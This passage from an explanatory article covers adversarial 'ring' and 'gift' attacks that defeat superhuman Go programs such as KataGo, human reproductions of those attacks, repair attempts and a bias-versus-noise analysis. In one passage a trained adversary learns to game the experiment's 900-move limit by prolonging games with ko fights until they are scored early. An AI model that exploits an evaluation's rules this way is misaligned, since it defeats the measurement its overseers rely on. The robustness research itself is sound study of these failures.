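A public trial supports the result of the two games against one person, which would be thin evidence on their own. Wang and colleagues ran the adversary on the Go server KGS for a month under the name Adversary0, where it played over 2,300 games at a strength of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30, for someone who has just learned the rules, down to 1, just below the dan ranks, so 17 kyu is still a beginner's rank. The adversary may be even weaker than that against people, because some of its games were against other users' KataGo bots, which fell for the ring attack.

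These results complete the cycle the researchers were looking for, with a novice as the third player.

The test has one significant flaw, which the team acknowledges. When the adversary played Wang, a novice, its search predicted Wang's moves using Latest's network without search. The team argues that the adversary would probably have lost even with an accurate model of Wang, since the attack doesn't work well even against checkpoint 39, an early and much weaker version of KataGo.

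The team did not test this prediction by building a model of a human opponent, but it is plausible. Knowing what an opponent will do helps the adversary only if the opponent is about to make a large mistake. The adversary's openings leave it far behind, so a person who plays sensibly and defends a large group when it is in danger will usually win without doing anything clever.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

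The researchers also tried the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

Those rates are far below the 97% against Latest, but a player who loses to novices should win no games at all against such programs. In the LessWrong discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the team compared the results with human ratings. Someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,245 and rank in the world's top 250. The team reasoned that since Leela Zero and ELF are stronger than any human, winning a few percent of games against them would ordinarily take a top professional, and perhaps a superhuman player.

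The second possibility seems unlikely. If ELF's rating was 4,245, as the researchers estimated from its games against professionals, a 3.5% win rate implies a rating of about 3,670 for the adversary, which is elite but below the best human. Five wins in 142 games is a small sample, consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to 8%. But even 1% would imply a rating of nearly 3,450, so the adversary was still winning by some means other than ordinary skill. According to the team, it won these games with the same ring attack.

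The adversary wins much less often against Leela Zero and ELF than against KataGo. One reason could be that its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it was often wrong about what the other programs would play. The team had not written the software needed to model them correctly, and wasn't sure better modeling would help.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, put more weight on the adversary's training, in which it had played about a million games learning how to lead KataGo into a ring. Other programs favour different moves, some of which could happen to make rings harder to build. Wu had entered ring positions by hand into the networks of Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent program based on AlphaZero's method, and all three massively misjudged them. So the attack probably transfers badly because the adversary learned to build rings against KataGo in particular, even though the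 other programs misjudge rings too. Wu thought an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would probably also win consistently.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

A human can set up the trap in a different way. Kellin Pelrine, the co-author who annotated the adversary's games, learned the method by studying its game records and then played without computer help.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
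|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot | normal online games on KGS | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | bot starts with 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | won with each handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | won |

JBXKata005, a 9-dan bot unconnected to the research team, was the strongest bot that people could play on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it, and captured its cyclic group even in the game he lost. That record is consistent with a true win rate as low as 68%, which would still be extraordinary against such a strong opponent.

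In the most startling game, an amateur beat the bot even though the bot started with nine stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

In the game at 100,000 visits, Pelrine played a newer KataGo network that Wu had trained for a tournament and should be at least as strong as Latest. This was a single game, as was the one against Leela Zero with the same amount of search, so the two games show only that such wins are possible.

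Pelrine's record against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits is more informative. Six wins in nine games are consistent with a true win rate between 30% and 93%, while the adversary's 8 wins in 132 games are consistent with a rate of at most about 12%. The search settings may have differed, but Pelrine seems to have transferred the attack to a new opponent much better than the program it came from. This makes sense because Pelrine understood the attack's purpose, could adjust when Leela Zero played something unexpected, and is far better at the rest of the game.

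Training the adversary took a huge number of queries to KataGo's network, but Pelrine had no access to Leela Zero's weights or outputs, and no large collection of its games to learn from. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it against a closed one.

Pelrine is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says his 6-dan rank is roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, and that its readers probably can't beat the AI themselves. The attack works for people who already read fights and count liberties well. A beginner who tried it would most likely lose the outer stones, or the rest of the board, long before the cyclic group was in danger.

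### Other players and the press

People outside the team soon reproduced the attack. Wang and colleagues report that people have used it to beat KataGo, ELF, Leela Zero, Sai, and FineArt, which is made by the Chinese company Tencent. They don't say how many games were played, so their report shows that the attack can work against each program but not how often it does.

The evidence is weaker for Golaxy, another strong Chinese program. A video on Bilibili shows Golaxy, FineArt and KataGo all misjudging prepared positions with rings. When the team cited the video on LessWrong, they had not confirmed the result, and they warned that a program can misjudge a prepared position even if no one could reach it in a real game. Humans have since beaten FineArt this way in real games, but Golaxy is not on the list of human wins. The person who posted the video also appears to have beaten several versions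 of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

Newspapers covered the story in February 2023. The English headline of the Asia Business Daily's article, *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, apparently reverses the result, since the article discusses a human victory. It quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, who suggested that the flaw may point to fundamental defects in deep learning. In the newspaper's English version, Russell adds that AI understands only special situations from past data and cannot generalise.

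Almost every middle-game position is new to KataGo, and it plays nearly all of them better than any human, so Russell's point about an inability to generalise can't be literally true of it. Its knowledge of Go fails to extend to positions with a ring, which is a narrower and stranger fault. Russell's other point, that people had been too quick to overestimate AI, holds up better.

### Whether to call such programs superhuman

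The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally said that Go was no longer "solved", and readers objected that nobody had ever solved it. Solving a game means working out the result of perfect play, which is a much higher standard than beating every human. The post's author accepted that the wording was unpopular and changed the title, but the new title led to a more substantive dispute.

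One commenter thought it misleading to say that humans beat these programs, because the humans carried out a strategy that another program had found. Finding it took what was then estimated at 7–14% of the compute that went into KataGo. The commenter compared this to training a program to beat a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying the simulation millions of times. If a person then played the winning line against Carlsen, the commenter considered it borderline whether that person would really be the one beating him.

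The post's author saw no problem with that case. Chess players prepare with computers all the time, and a player who wins with a line from a computer, a friend or a book has still won. Pelrine could not have memorised the moves, because there are far too many possible games. The adversary supplied an idea, and Pelrine had to work out how to apply it on each new board, much as a player does with a trainer's lesson. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any comparable flaw. A computer would surely find weaknesses in Carlsen's play, but only another top grandmaster could exploit them.

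The commenter's second objection was that the flaw might be unique to KataGo, but they withdrew it after the team described the results against Leela Zero and ELF. When someone asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, another participant concluded that the program was "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

The first objection has some historical support. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it constantly, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before their adversary did. This affects who deserves credit for the discovery, but Pelrine still won 14 games out of 15 while playing without a computer.

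The two sides hardly disagree about the facts, but they use "superhuman" differently. Wang and colleagues, who use the word in their own title, mean strength as measured by ratings against opponents who play ordinary Go. Latest clearly qualifies by that measure. If "superhuman" means that no human can beat the program, the post's title was right about every program on which people had carried out the attack. The safest description is that these programs are better than any human who tries to win by playing good Go.

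### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin tried to win by playing good Go and needed a handicap, starting each game with two black stones on the board and winning the match 2–1.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 or 299 |
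| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Details of the first game come from 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, and details of the third come from 강 (2026), *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*. For the second game, 천 (2026) reports 290 moves in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, while the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026) reports 299 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*.

The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报, had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. The same report values the two stones at about 17 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, gives Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game.

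That 99% is a poor guide to how hard the match was, because it is calculated as if both sides will go on playing like the program. Professionals usually lose from that position. According to Lantz, in *go lives*, FineArt gives two stones to any professional who challenges it on the Fox server and wins about 90% of the games, perhaps slightly fewer against the very best. Lee Sedol, who lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016, says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he too has lost to AI with a two-stone handicap. If Shin had a 15% chance in each game, the chance of winning at least two of the three was about 6%. But the online games are casual, with a minute per move, and five hours of thinking time must have raised Shin's odds.

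Shin mostly tried to protect the initial lead. In the second game, Shin opened with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence that used to confuse Go programs. According to 羊城晚报, the reason was that a long corner sequence fills a good part of the board and leaves the program less room to catch up, not that KataGo might misplay it. In the third game, Shin avoided heavy fighting, took solid territory and kept checking the score until the end. None of these accounts mentions a ring-shaped group.

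Some coverage overstated the result. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it repeatedly by early 2023. 천 more carefully calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. Live in the Future's unsigned article *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes Shin as saying that beating AI on even terms is impossible at this point.

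The best player in the world received a two-stone handicap from KataGo and won slightly more games than it did, while a strong amateur had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and won. The programs and time limits were different, so the two handicaps aren't precisely comparable, but no plausible difference in settings would explain so large a gap.

### Ke Jie's remarks in August 2026

A month later Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat even the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke explained that researchers had set a very weak AI against strong ones, and that humans then found they could do the same. The human plays chaotic moves, and the program passively follows along and is gradually worn down. Ke said this works even when the program starts with nine stones. He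 described it as exploiting a bug and did not claim superior strength.

Ke also said that knowing about the bug in 2017 would have been enough to beat AlphaGo. Nobody can check that, because DeepMind retired the program.

The remarks are hard to use as evidence about any particular weakness because, as 三言财经 reports them, Ke does not mention ring-shaped groups, name the researchers, or say which current programs have lost and how often. Ke, a former world number one, evidently believes that the strongest programs are still beatable in this way in 2026, but a livestream opinion can't show whether the ring attack works on KataGo's newer networks.

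## Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer and outside researchers have tried three kinds of repair: adding ring positions to the training data, training KataGo against one adversary after another, and replacing its convolutional network with a transformer. Each repair produced a program that beat the original cyclic adversary in nearly every game but then lost most of its games to a new ring attack, even with thousands of visits per move.

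### Ring positions in the training data

Beginning in December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions that David Wu had written by hand, based on the cyclic-adversary's attack. Wu added more positions as online players found other kinds of rings, and Tseng and colleagues report that the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Ordinary self-play rarely exposes the error, but if a game starts a few moves before the capture, the search can find the capture, and the result contradicts the value head's prediction. Once the network evaluates those late positions correctly, searches from slightly earlier positions can use those evaluations. The correction probably spreads backwards from the capture in this way.

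KataGo's training data grew by about 266 million positions between the last network trained without ring positions and one released in May 2023. Only 0.08% of the games were seeded with ring positions, so about 200,000 of the new positions came from those games, assuming they contribute as many positions as other games do.

The May 2023 network stopped the original attack. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the cyclic-adversary while playing without search. This gave the adversary a win rate of 5.9%, compared with 100% against Latest. Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary's win rate falls to zero when the repaired KataGo uses search.

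Wang and colleagues then trained the cyclic-adversary further against the May 2023 network, for 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when the network used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when it used 100,000. The second sample is small and is consistent with a true win rate from about 7% to 33%. The attack still formed a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board rather than in a corner. This change would make little difference to a human who had learned to defend against the ring in the corner.

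### The December 2023 network

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on 3.3 times as much data since the repair began as it had by May. Tseng and colleagues attacked that month's strongest network, which has a newer 18-block convolutional design.

The continuous-adversary started from the adversary that had beaten the May network. It trained for another 1,098 GPU-days against progressively newer KataGo networks as they came out. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

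The adversary's inside group had nearly the same shape in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had made KataGo resistant to many versions of the attack, which pushed the adversary towards one that still worked. At least one other version must have remained, because an adversary they trained later, with a much larger ring, beat the same December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits.

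### The gift attack

The gift-adversary exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early checkpoint of the cyclic-adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack, hoping this would encourage it to explore. After 1,697 more GPU-days, it won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits.

The attack depends on the rule against repeating a position:

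1. The victim has a single stone next to one of the adversary's dead groups. It adds a second stone beside the first, for no good reason.
2. The adversary captures both stones.
3. The victim would like to capture the capturing stone, but that would restore the position from before step 1, so the rules forbid it.
4. While the victim plays elsewhere, the adversary makes a second eye, and its dead group is alive.

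*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones on move 206, which did no harm. On move 263 Black made an eye at the top of the board, after which offering two stones there would bring Black's whole group back to life. KataGo did so on move 344 but was still ahead. It made the same mistake on the left side on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

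KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input includes a map of the points where the rule forbids a move. But the map covers only the current position, so it doesn't mark the recapture as forbidden until after the gift. The gift is still a strange move, because it would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal.

More search largely stops the gift-adversary, whose win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. The damage always follows the gift within a few moves, so a search that looks at the gift closely enough will find it, but ring traps can take many more moves to play out.

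During training, the gift-adversary also learned to exploit the experiment's 900-move limit by using long ko fights to prolong games until the program stopped them and scored the board as it stood. These games reached 59% of the total. The researchers first counted them as losses for the adversary, which cut the share to 22%, and then penalized them more heavily than any normal loss, which cut it to zero.

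### February 2024 and the bigger ring

After Tseng and colleagues disclosed both attacks, Wu added positions from them to KataGo's training in February 2024. The continuous-adversary won 3% of its games against a May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. The gift-adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The continuous-adversary's win rate also fell faster than the cyclic-adversary's had after the first repair, which took several hundred million training steps.

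The researchers then trained one more adversary, called the big-adversary, against the May 2024 network. It builds a larger, oblong ring. After only 293 GPU-days of further training, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

| Adversary | Started from | Further training (GPU-days) | KataGo network | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
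| may23-adversary | cyclic-adversary | 1,155 | May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| continuous-adversary | may23-adversary | 1,098 | December 2023 | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| gift-adversary | early checkpoint | 1,697 | December 2023 | 91% at 512 |
| big-adversary | may23-adversary | 293 | May 2024 | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |

The table does not show that KataGo became easier to attack. The big-adversary benefited from all the training that went into the may23-adversary, and Tseng and colleagues think the continuous-adversary was slow partly because of its long series of opponents. The big-adversary also beats older networks, so the weakness it exploits predates the February positions, which did not cover it.

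Pelrine reproduced all three later attacks against the December network without computer help during the games. The gift attack worked only when KataGo played without search, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. For the attack to work, KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to play it but not search the area closely enough to find what follows, a balance that is hard for a human to control.

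Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous attack at 512 visits. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off and capture the ring's tail with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. The threat was worth playing for its own sake, which may have helped hide the danger to the rest of the ring. The bigger ring was much easier, and he won on his third attempt, against 4,096 visits, after aiming for a large ring with an eye and giving his own surrounding groups plenty of liberties.

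### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeded positions cover only the attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to find and repair many attacks by training a victim and an adversary in turn, starting with Latest and the cyclic-adversary. They trained the victim until its results against the adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, a much larger share of adversarial data than KataGo's official training used.

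With 256 visits, every victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. It usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because its training data included games from every previous round. But few victims reached 100%, although their opponents played badly in every other respect, and the victims kept losing often when they searched very little. The training also made the victims somewhat weaker in ordinary play, though the final victim still played far better than any human.

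Each time, the adversary found a different kind of ring. In the first round, it built a small living group inside a ring that had an eye. In the second, the inside group was very large. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed an area and let the victim invade it. In doing so, the victim cut off the inside group and closed the ring around it. The seventh and eighth adversaries built kos into the inside group, and the ninth used a small diamond of stones. Pelrine concludes that a player who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all.

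The ninth adversary trained against the final victim, which was never trained against it in turn. It won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against victims using 512 visits or fewer. Its total training, including that of the original cyclic-adversary, took 26% as much compute as the victim's.

This adversary had learned from all the previous rounds, which an outside attacker could not do. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries that played only against the final victim.

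| Adversary | Started from | Share of victim's compute | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| atari-adversary | early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| stall-adversary | cyclic-adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% |

The atari-adversary gets the victim to build a ring out of bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. The connection is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the two points, the owner can play on the other. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which the first joint appears on move 24 and a large ring has formed by move 102. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones in atari, then plays into one of the joints. The victim completes the connection, but this fills a liberty the ring needed, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the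 next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

The stall-adversary passes on its first few moves. When it plays Black, the victim could win immediately on komi by passing in reply, but a KataGo setting prevented this. The attack no longer works as Black when that setting is off, although the researchers expect that training with the setting off would have produced another cyclic attack.

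In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of this research, one reader thought that some of the new attacks seemed to exploit a general failure to search far enough ahead rather than the same weakness as before. KataGo's developer replied that the atari attack, and the attack on the transformer described below, were still attacks on cyclic groups.

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. Once the cyclic-adversary had mastered rings, it quickly learned to beat Latest at high search. But both new adversaries stopped improving while still losing nearly every game at 4,096 visits. More training might have helped them, since the cyclic-adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before its breakthrough. The ninth adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that winning attacks exist at high search, but not that an outsider could find one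 with little compute.

Training against varied attacks also seems to have given broader protection than KataGo's seeded positions. The ninth adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the official December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The continuous-adversary, which had trained against that network's predecessors, won about 5% against the final victim of the nine rounds.

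The experiment may understate what this method could achieve, because several of its attacks were weak. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims with as few as 16 visits, so the next victim had little to learn from them. These attacks were weak because training adversaries takes so much compute. Over the nine rounds, attack took 5,114 GPU-days and defence took 282. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but generating those attacks would have to take much less compute. They also suggest training methods that maintain a population of strategies, and defences that keep learning while an attacker is probing them.

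### A transformer in place of convolution

When Tseng and colleagues began their work, all the Go programs known to fall for the ring attack probably used convolutional networks, which pass information across the board in short steps. To test whether this caused the weakness, they trained a program with a vision transformer, which divides its input into patches and can pass information directly between any two of them in a single layer. Their network has 16 layers and divides the board into patches of two by two points. It has the same inputs and outputs as KataGo's usual networks, and it learned entirely from its own self-play.

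The program, ViT-victim, took 563 GPU-days to train, less than 3% of the estimate for Latest, but it needs far more search to play well. Its estimated rating is 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record at the time, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. With 65,536 visits, it beat the professional Yilun Yang and split two games with another professional, Ryan Li. It lost to Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger, for which KataGo had special training positions that ViT-victim did not.

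The original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer ViT-victim at 512 visits, without any training against it. It had similarly won a few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Another 409 GPU-days of training produced ViT-adversary, which won 78% of its games against ViT-victim at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat ViT-victim with a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of the new attacks to carry out.

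The researchers also tested the transformer, ViT-victim, on a position they built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black is winning, but at 512 visits ViT-victim gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning over ten trials. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. The error therefore came from the ring rather than just the crowded board. At 2,048 visits, ViT-victim evaluated the original position correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance.

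For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional network in much the same way. The ViT-adversary also beat this network, so its attack does not depend on anything specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the cyclic-adversary early in training, and more vulnerable as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

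These results show that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, though convolution may still make it worse, and a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help. If the network were too shallow to take in the whole board, it should do better on smaller boards, but the ViT-adversary still beats it on 13 by 13. A transformer could also learn the repeated counting that Wu suspects in convolutional networks.

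Convolution is not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. Self-play may never expose the flaw in how a program judges ring-shaped groups, because its opponent has the same blind spots. They also do not rule out a more general fault in deep learning.

### A network that combines both designs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs in a network called ResTNet, which places transformer blocks between convolutional ones. (This Wu is Tai-Lin Wu, not KataGo's developer.) For full-sized boards, they compared a version with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks with a network of ten convolutional blocks. They trained both on a million games between strong human players.

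The test used 24 openings from games by the cyclic-adversary, each with a ring already on the board. Each network played every opening 30 times against the cyclic-adversary, for a total of 720 games.

| | Ten convolutional blocks | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Mean squared error in predicting who ends up owning the stones | 2.58 | 1.07 |

ResTNet clearly does better, and it is also somewhat stronger at ordinary Go. But its predictions of who owns a ring are still poor. Ownership predictions run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a network that always predicted 0, favouring neither player, would have a mean squared error of at most 1. ResTNet's average error is slightly above 1, although it correctly gives the ring to the attacker in the example that Ju and colleagues illustrate.

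The loss rate is also less certain than its stated margin of about three percentage points suggests, because thirty games from one opening are not thirty independent tests and 24 openings are a small sample. More importantly, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet. ViT-victim lost 2.5% of games before the adversary adapted to it and 78% afterwards. The two experiments used different starting positions, but they give no reason to expect that ResTNet would resist an adversary trained to beat it.

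The comparison network, which learned only from human games, offers some evidence that self-play is not the only cause of the weakness. It lost 70% of the games that began with a ring, and in the illustrated example it credited the doomed stones to their owner. The evidence is limited, because a weak network can lose such positions for other reasons. It would fit the idea that the networks saw too few endangered rings, which are rare in human games as well.

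### The human standard

No Go program can be expected to win every game, so Tseng and colleagues had to define a successful repair. One of their definitions is human robustness, which means that the program never reaches a point where a human of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and reliably get a much better result.

Suppose KataGo has one move left to save its ring and is about to play elsewhere. An observer who knows everything about the game stops it and asks an amateur, who has not seen what happens next, to choose the move. KataGo fails the test if amateurs would consistently save the game by capturing the inside group.

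The observer is needed because a human playing alongside KataGo could not know when it was about to go wrong. The human must also act intentionally. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which occasionally saves a group they didn't know was in danger. Tseng and colleagues exclude such accidents because the protection disappears as soon as the beginner learns to play more efficiently. They also limit the test to opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute and access to the program's network. Otherwise any program would fail against an opponent that played perfectly until a human took over, then resigned.

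Tseng and colleagues conclude that every repaired program fails. An amateur could defend against the main ring attacks by capturing the inside group, which has few liberties and cannot escape. The amateur could stop the gift attack by not offering the stones, and the atari attack by not filling the ring's last spare liberty. Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs would get these decisions right virtually every time.

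That figure is their judgement of the positions, not the result of an experiment with amateurs. In a trial, stopping the game would itself be a hint, because someone who takes over for a single move in a game that seems won will look for danger more carefully than usual. Mixing in ordinary positions would reduce this problem. Still, moves such as capturing a trapped group are so basic that the conclusion is probably right for most of the attacks.

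### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

All these tests used networks from May 2024 or earlier, and KataGo has changed a lot since. KataGo's training site records a larger convolutional design in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because supporting it would have taken extra software work. Still larger networks followed in spring 2026. KataGo added support for transformers in July 2026 and started switching its self-play to them in late August. By September the developers described training as fast and healthy, but thought flaws in it were keeping the transformers from reaching full strength. In November 2026 the strongest rated network on the site was a transformer.

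None of the site's updates mentions ring-shaped groups, and no published test of a 2025 or 2026 KataGo network on them has turned up.

The earlier results leave open whether KataGo's new transformers have the weakness. ViT-victim shows that a transformer can have it, but that network was small, briefly trained and had no seeded positions in its training. KataGo's new transformers are much stronger and belong to a training run that has included ring positions since 2022. It is not clear from the updates whether the developers still add new ones.

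The site's strength ratings can't settle the question either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, in which neither player is likely to set the trap. Replaying the old adversaries would take little effort but could easily give false reassurance, since the May 2024 network also beat them and still lost to a new one.

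## Why the error is systematic and not random noise

Any Go program misjudges some positions badly, so KataGo's losses alone don't show whether it makes scattered mistakes that a clever opponent has learned to find or repeats the same mistake. Wang and colleagues don't put the question in statistical terms. The model below and the comparisons based on it are inferences from published results, not findings of the papers.

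### Bias and noise

Noise is error with a mean of zero, so it cancels out when enough estimates are averaged. A systematic error, or bias, keeps the same sign whenever a certain condition holds. The condition has to be stated in advance, without knowing which positions KataGo gets wrong. Otherwise any set of mistakes would count as systematic, because the condition could be defined as "positions that KataGo misjudges". Here the condition is that a large group forms a closed loop around enemy stones, which anyone can check by tracing the stones.

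Taking values from the point of view of the ring's owner, the value head's estimate for a position x of type T is

v̂(x) = v(x) + b(T) + e(x)

where v(x) is the result if both sides play perfectly, b(T) is the average error over all positions of type T, and e(x) is the remaining error, which averages zero within the type. The mean squared error is then b(T)² plus the variance of e. The claim is that b is large and positive for big rings that can be captured, even if it is close to zero over Go positions in general.

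Whether an error counts as noise depends on what varies between runs. As *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) explains, textbook treatments usually retrain a model several times and define bias as the error that the retrained models share. That paper instead keeps one model fixed, repeats the same task with random variation in the input and the sampling, and measures what share of the total error is variance.

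One published result allows a similar calculation for a Go program. In ten searches of a hand-built ring position that Black was winning, the transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. The correct figure is 0, so the bias is 0.799 and its square is 0.638. Tseng and colleagues don't report the spread of the ten results, but the square of a probability is never larger than the probability, so the mean squared error is at most 0.799. Squared bias therefore makes up at least 79.9% of the mean squared error.

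That rules out bad luck in the search, but this one position could still be an anomaly. The comparison with the broken ring is stronger evidence against that, because changing one stone lowered the estimate to 1.7%.

### Why averaging removes noise and leaves bias

The value of a move in KataGo's search is an average of many network estimates. Suppose each estimate has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of a sum of n errors is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

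s² (r + (1 − r)/n)

| Correlation r | Number of estimates n | Share of the variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 4,096 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10,000,000 | 90% |

Averaging 4,096 estimates with independent errors makes the typical error 64 times smaller. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the error only about as much as 1.1 independent estimates would, and more search gives almost no further improvement.

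Bias is one source of such correlation. Most positions in the search tree still contain the ring, so their estimates share the same b(T), and averaging does not remove that shared error. Nobody has published a measurement of r for KataGo, and 0.9 is only an illustration.

The network's errors within a search tree are correlated even in ordinary play, and KataGo gains strength by correcting for this. A feature called subtree value bias correction groups the positions in the tree by the location of the last two moves and the pattern of stones around the latest one. For each group, it compares the network's first estimates with the averages from deeper search, then subtracts 35% of the typical difference from the network's estimates. This would not help if the errors within a tree were independent, but according to KataGo's documentation, it is worth 30 to 60 Elo.

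This correction should do little for rings until the search reaches a capture. It depends on a difference between the first estimate and the deeper ones, and while the deeper positions still contain the ring, all the estimates are too high by a similar amount. Tseng and colleagues had the correction turned on in their evaluations, at 45%, and several ring attacks still worked at 65,536 visits.

In seven of the ten last-chance positions, KataGo still preferred a losing move at 5,000 visits. Independent errors would shrink from the first few visits, and averaging over 5,000 would reduce them by a factor of about 70. More search does correct many ring positions, and both results fit a search that goes wrong until it gets as far as the capture.

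### What each account predicts

| Test | If the errors were noise | If KataGo has a bias about rings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New positions with rings | errors at the usual low rate | errors again and again | the adversary builds a new ring each game and wins 97% |
| Direction | some doomed rings rated safe, some safe rings rated doomed | doomed rings rated safe, safe rings judged correctly | fits bias, but without published counts |
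| Opening the loop | no consistent effect | the error disappears | it disappears |
| More search | the error soon averages out | the error lasts until the search reaches the capture | five of five hard positions still misplayed at a billion visits |
| Other programs | errors in unrelated places | similar programs share the error | Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, MiniGo and a transformer share it |
| Human use | no rule to learn | a person can learn the rule and apply it | Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot |

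Some of these tests are much stronger than others. The first row is evidence of a systematic error only because the positions are new. A trained network is a fixed function, so it would repeat even a freak error whenever it was given the same position.

Lost games also can't show whether the network's errors lean one way. If a ring is doomed, its owner's true winning chance is zero, so any error must be an overestimate. Testing for a lean would also require checking how often the network rates safe rings as doomed. David Wu says it judges safe rings correctly, but he hasn't published a tally.

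Opening the loop is the best test in the table of whether the error is systematic, because it changes one feature of the board and leaves the rest almost alone. Pelrine's use of the attack is nearly as good as evidence, because he could not have learned a general method from the adversary's games if its wins had been unrelated accidents.

The size of the error matters as well as its direction. In log loss, where a 99% forecast costs 0.01 if right and 4.6 if wrong, a well-calibrated program whose 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time pays on average

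0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.056

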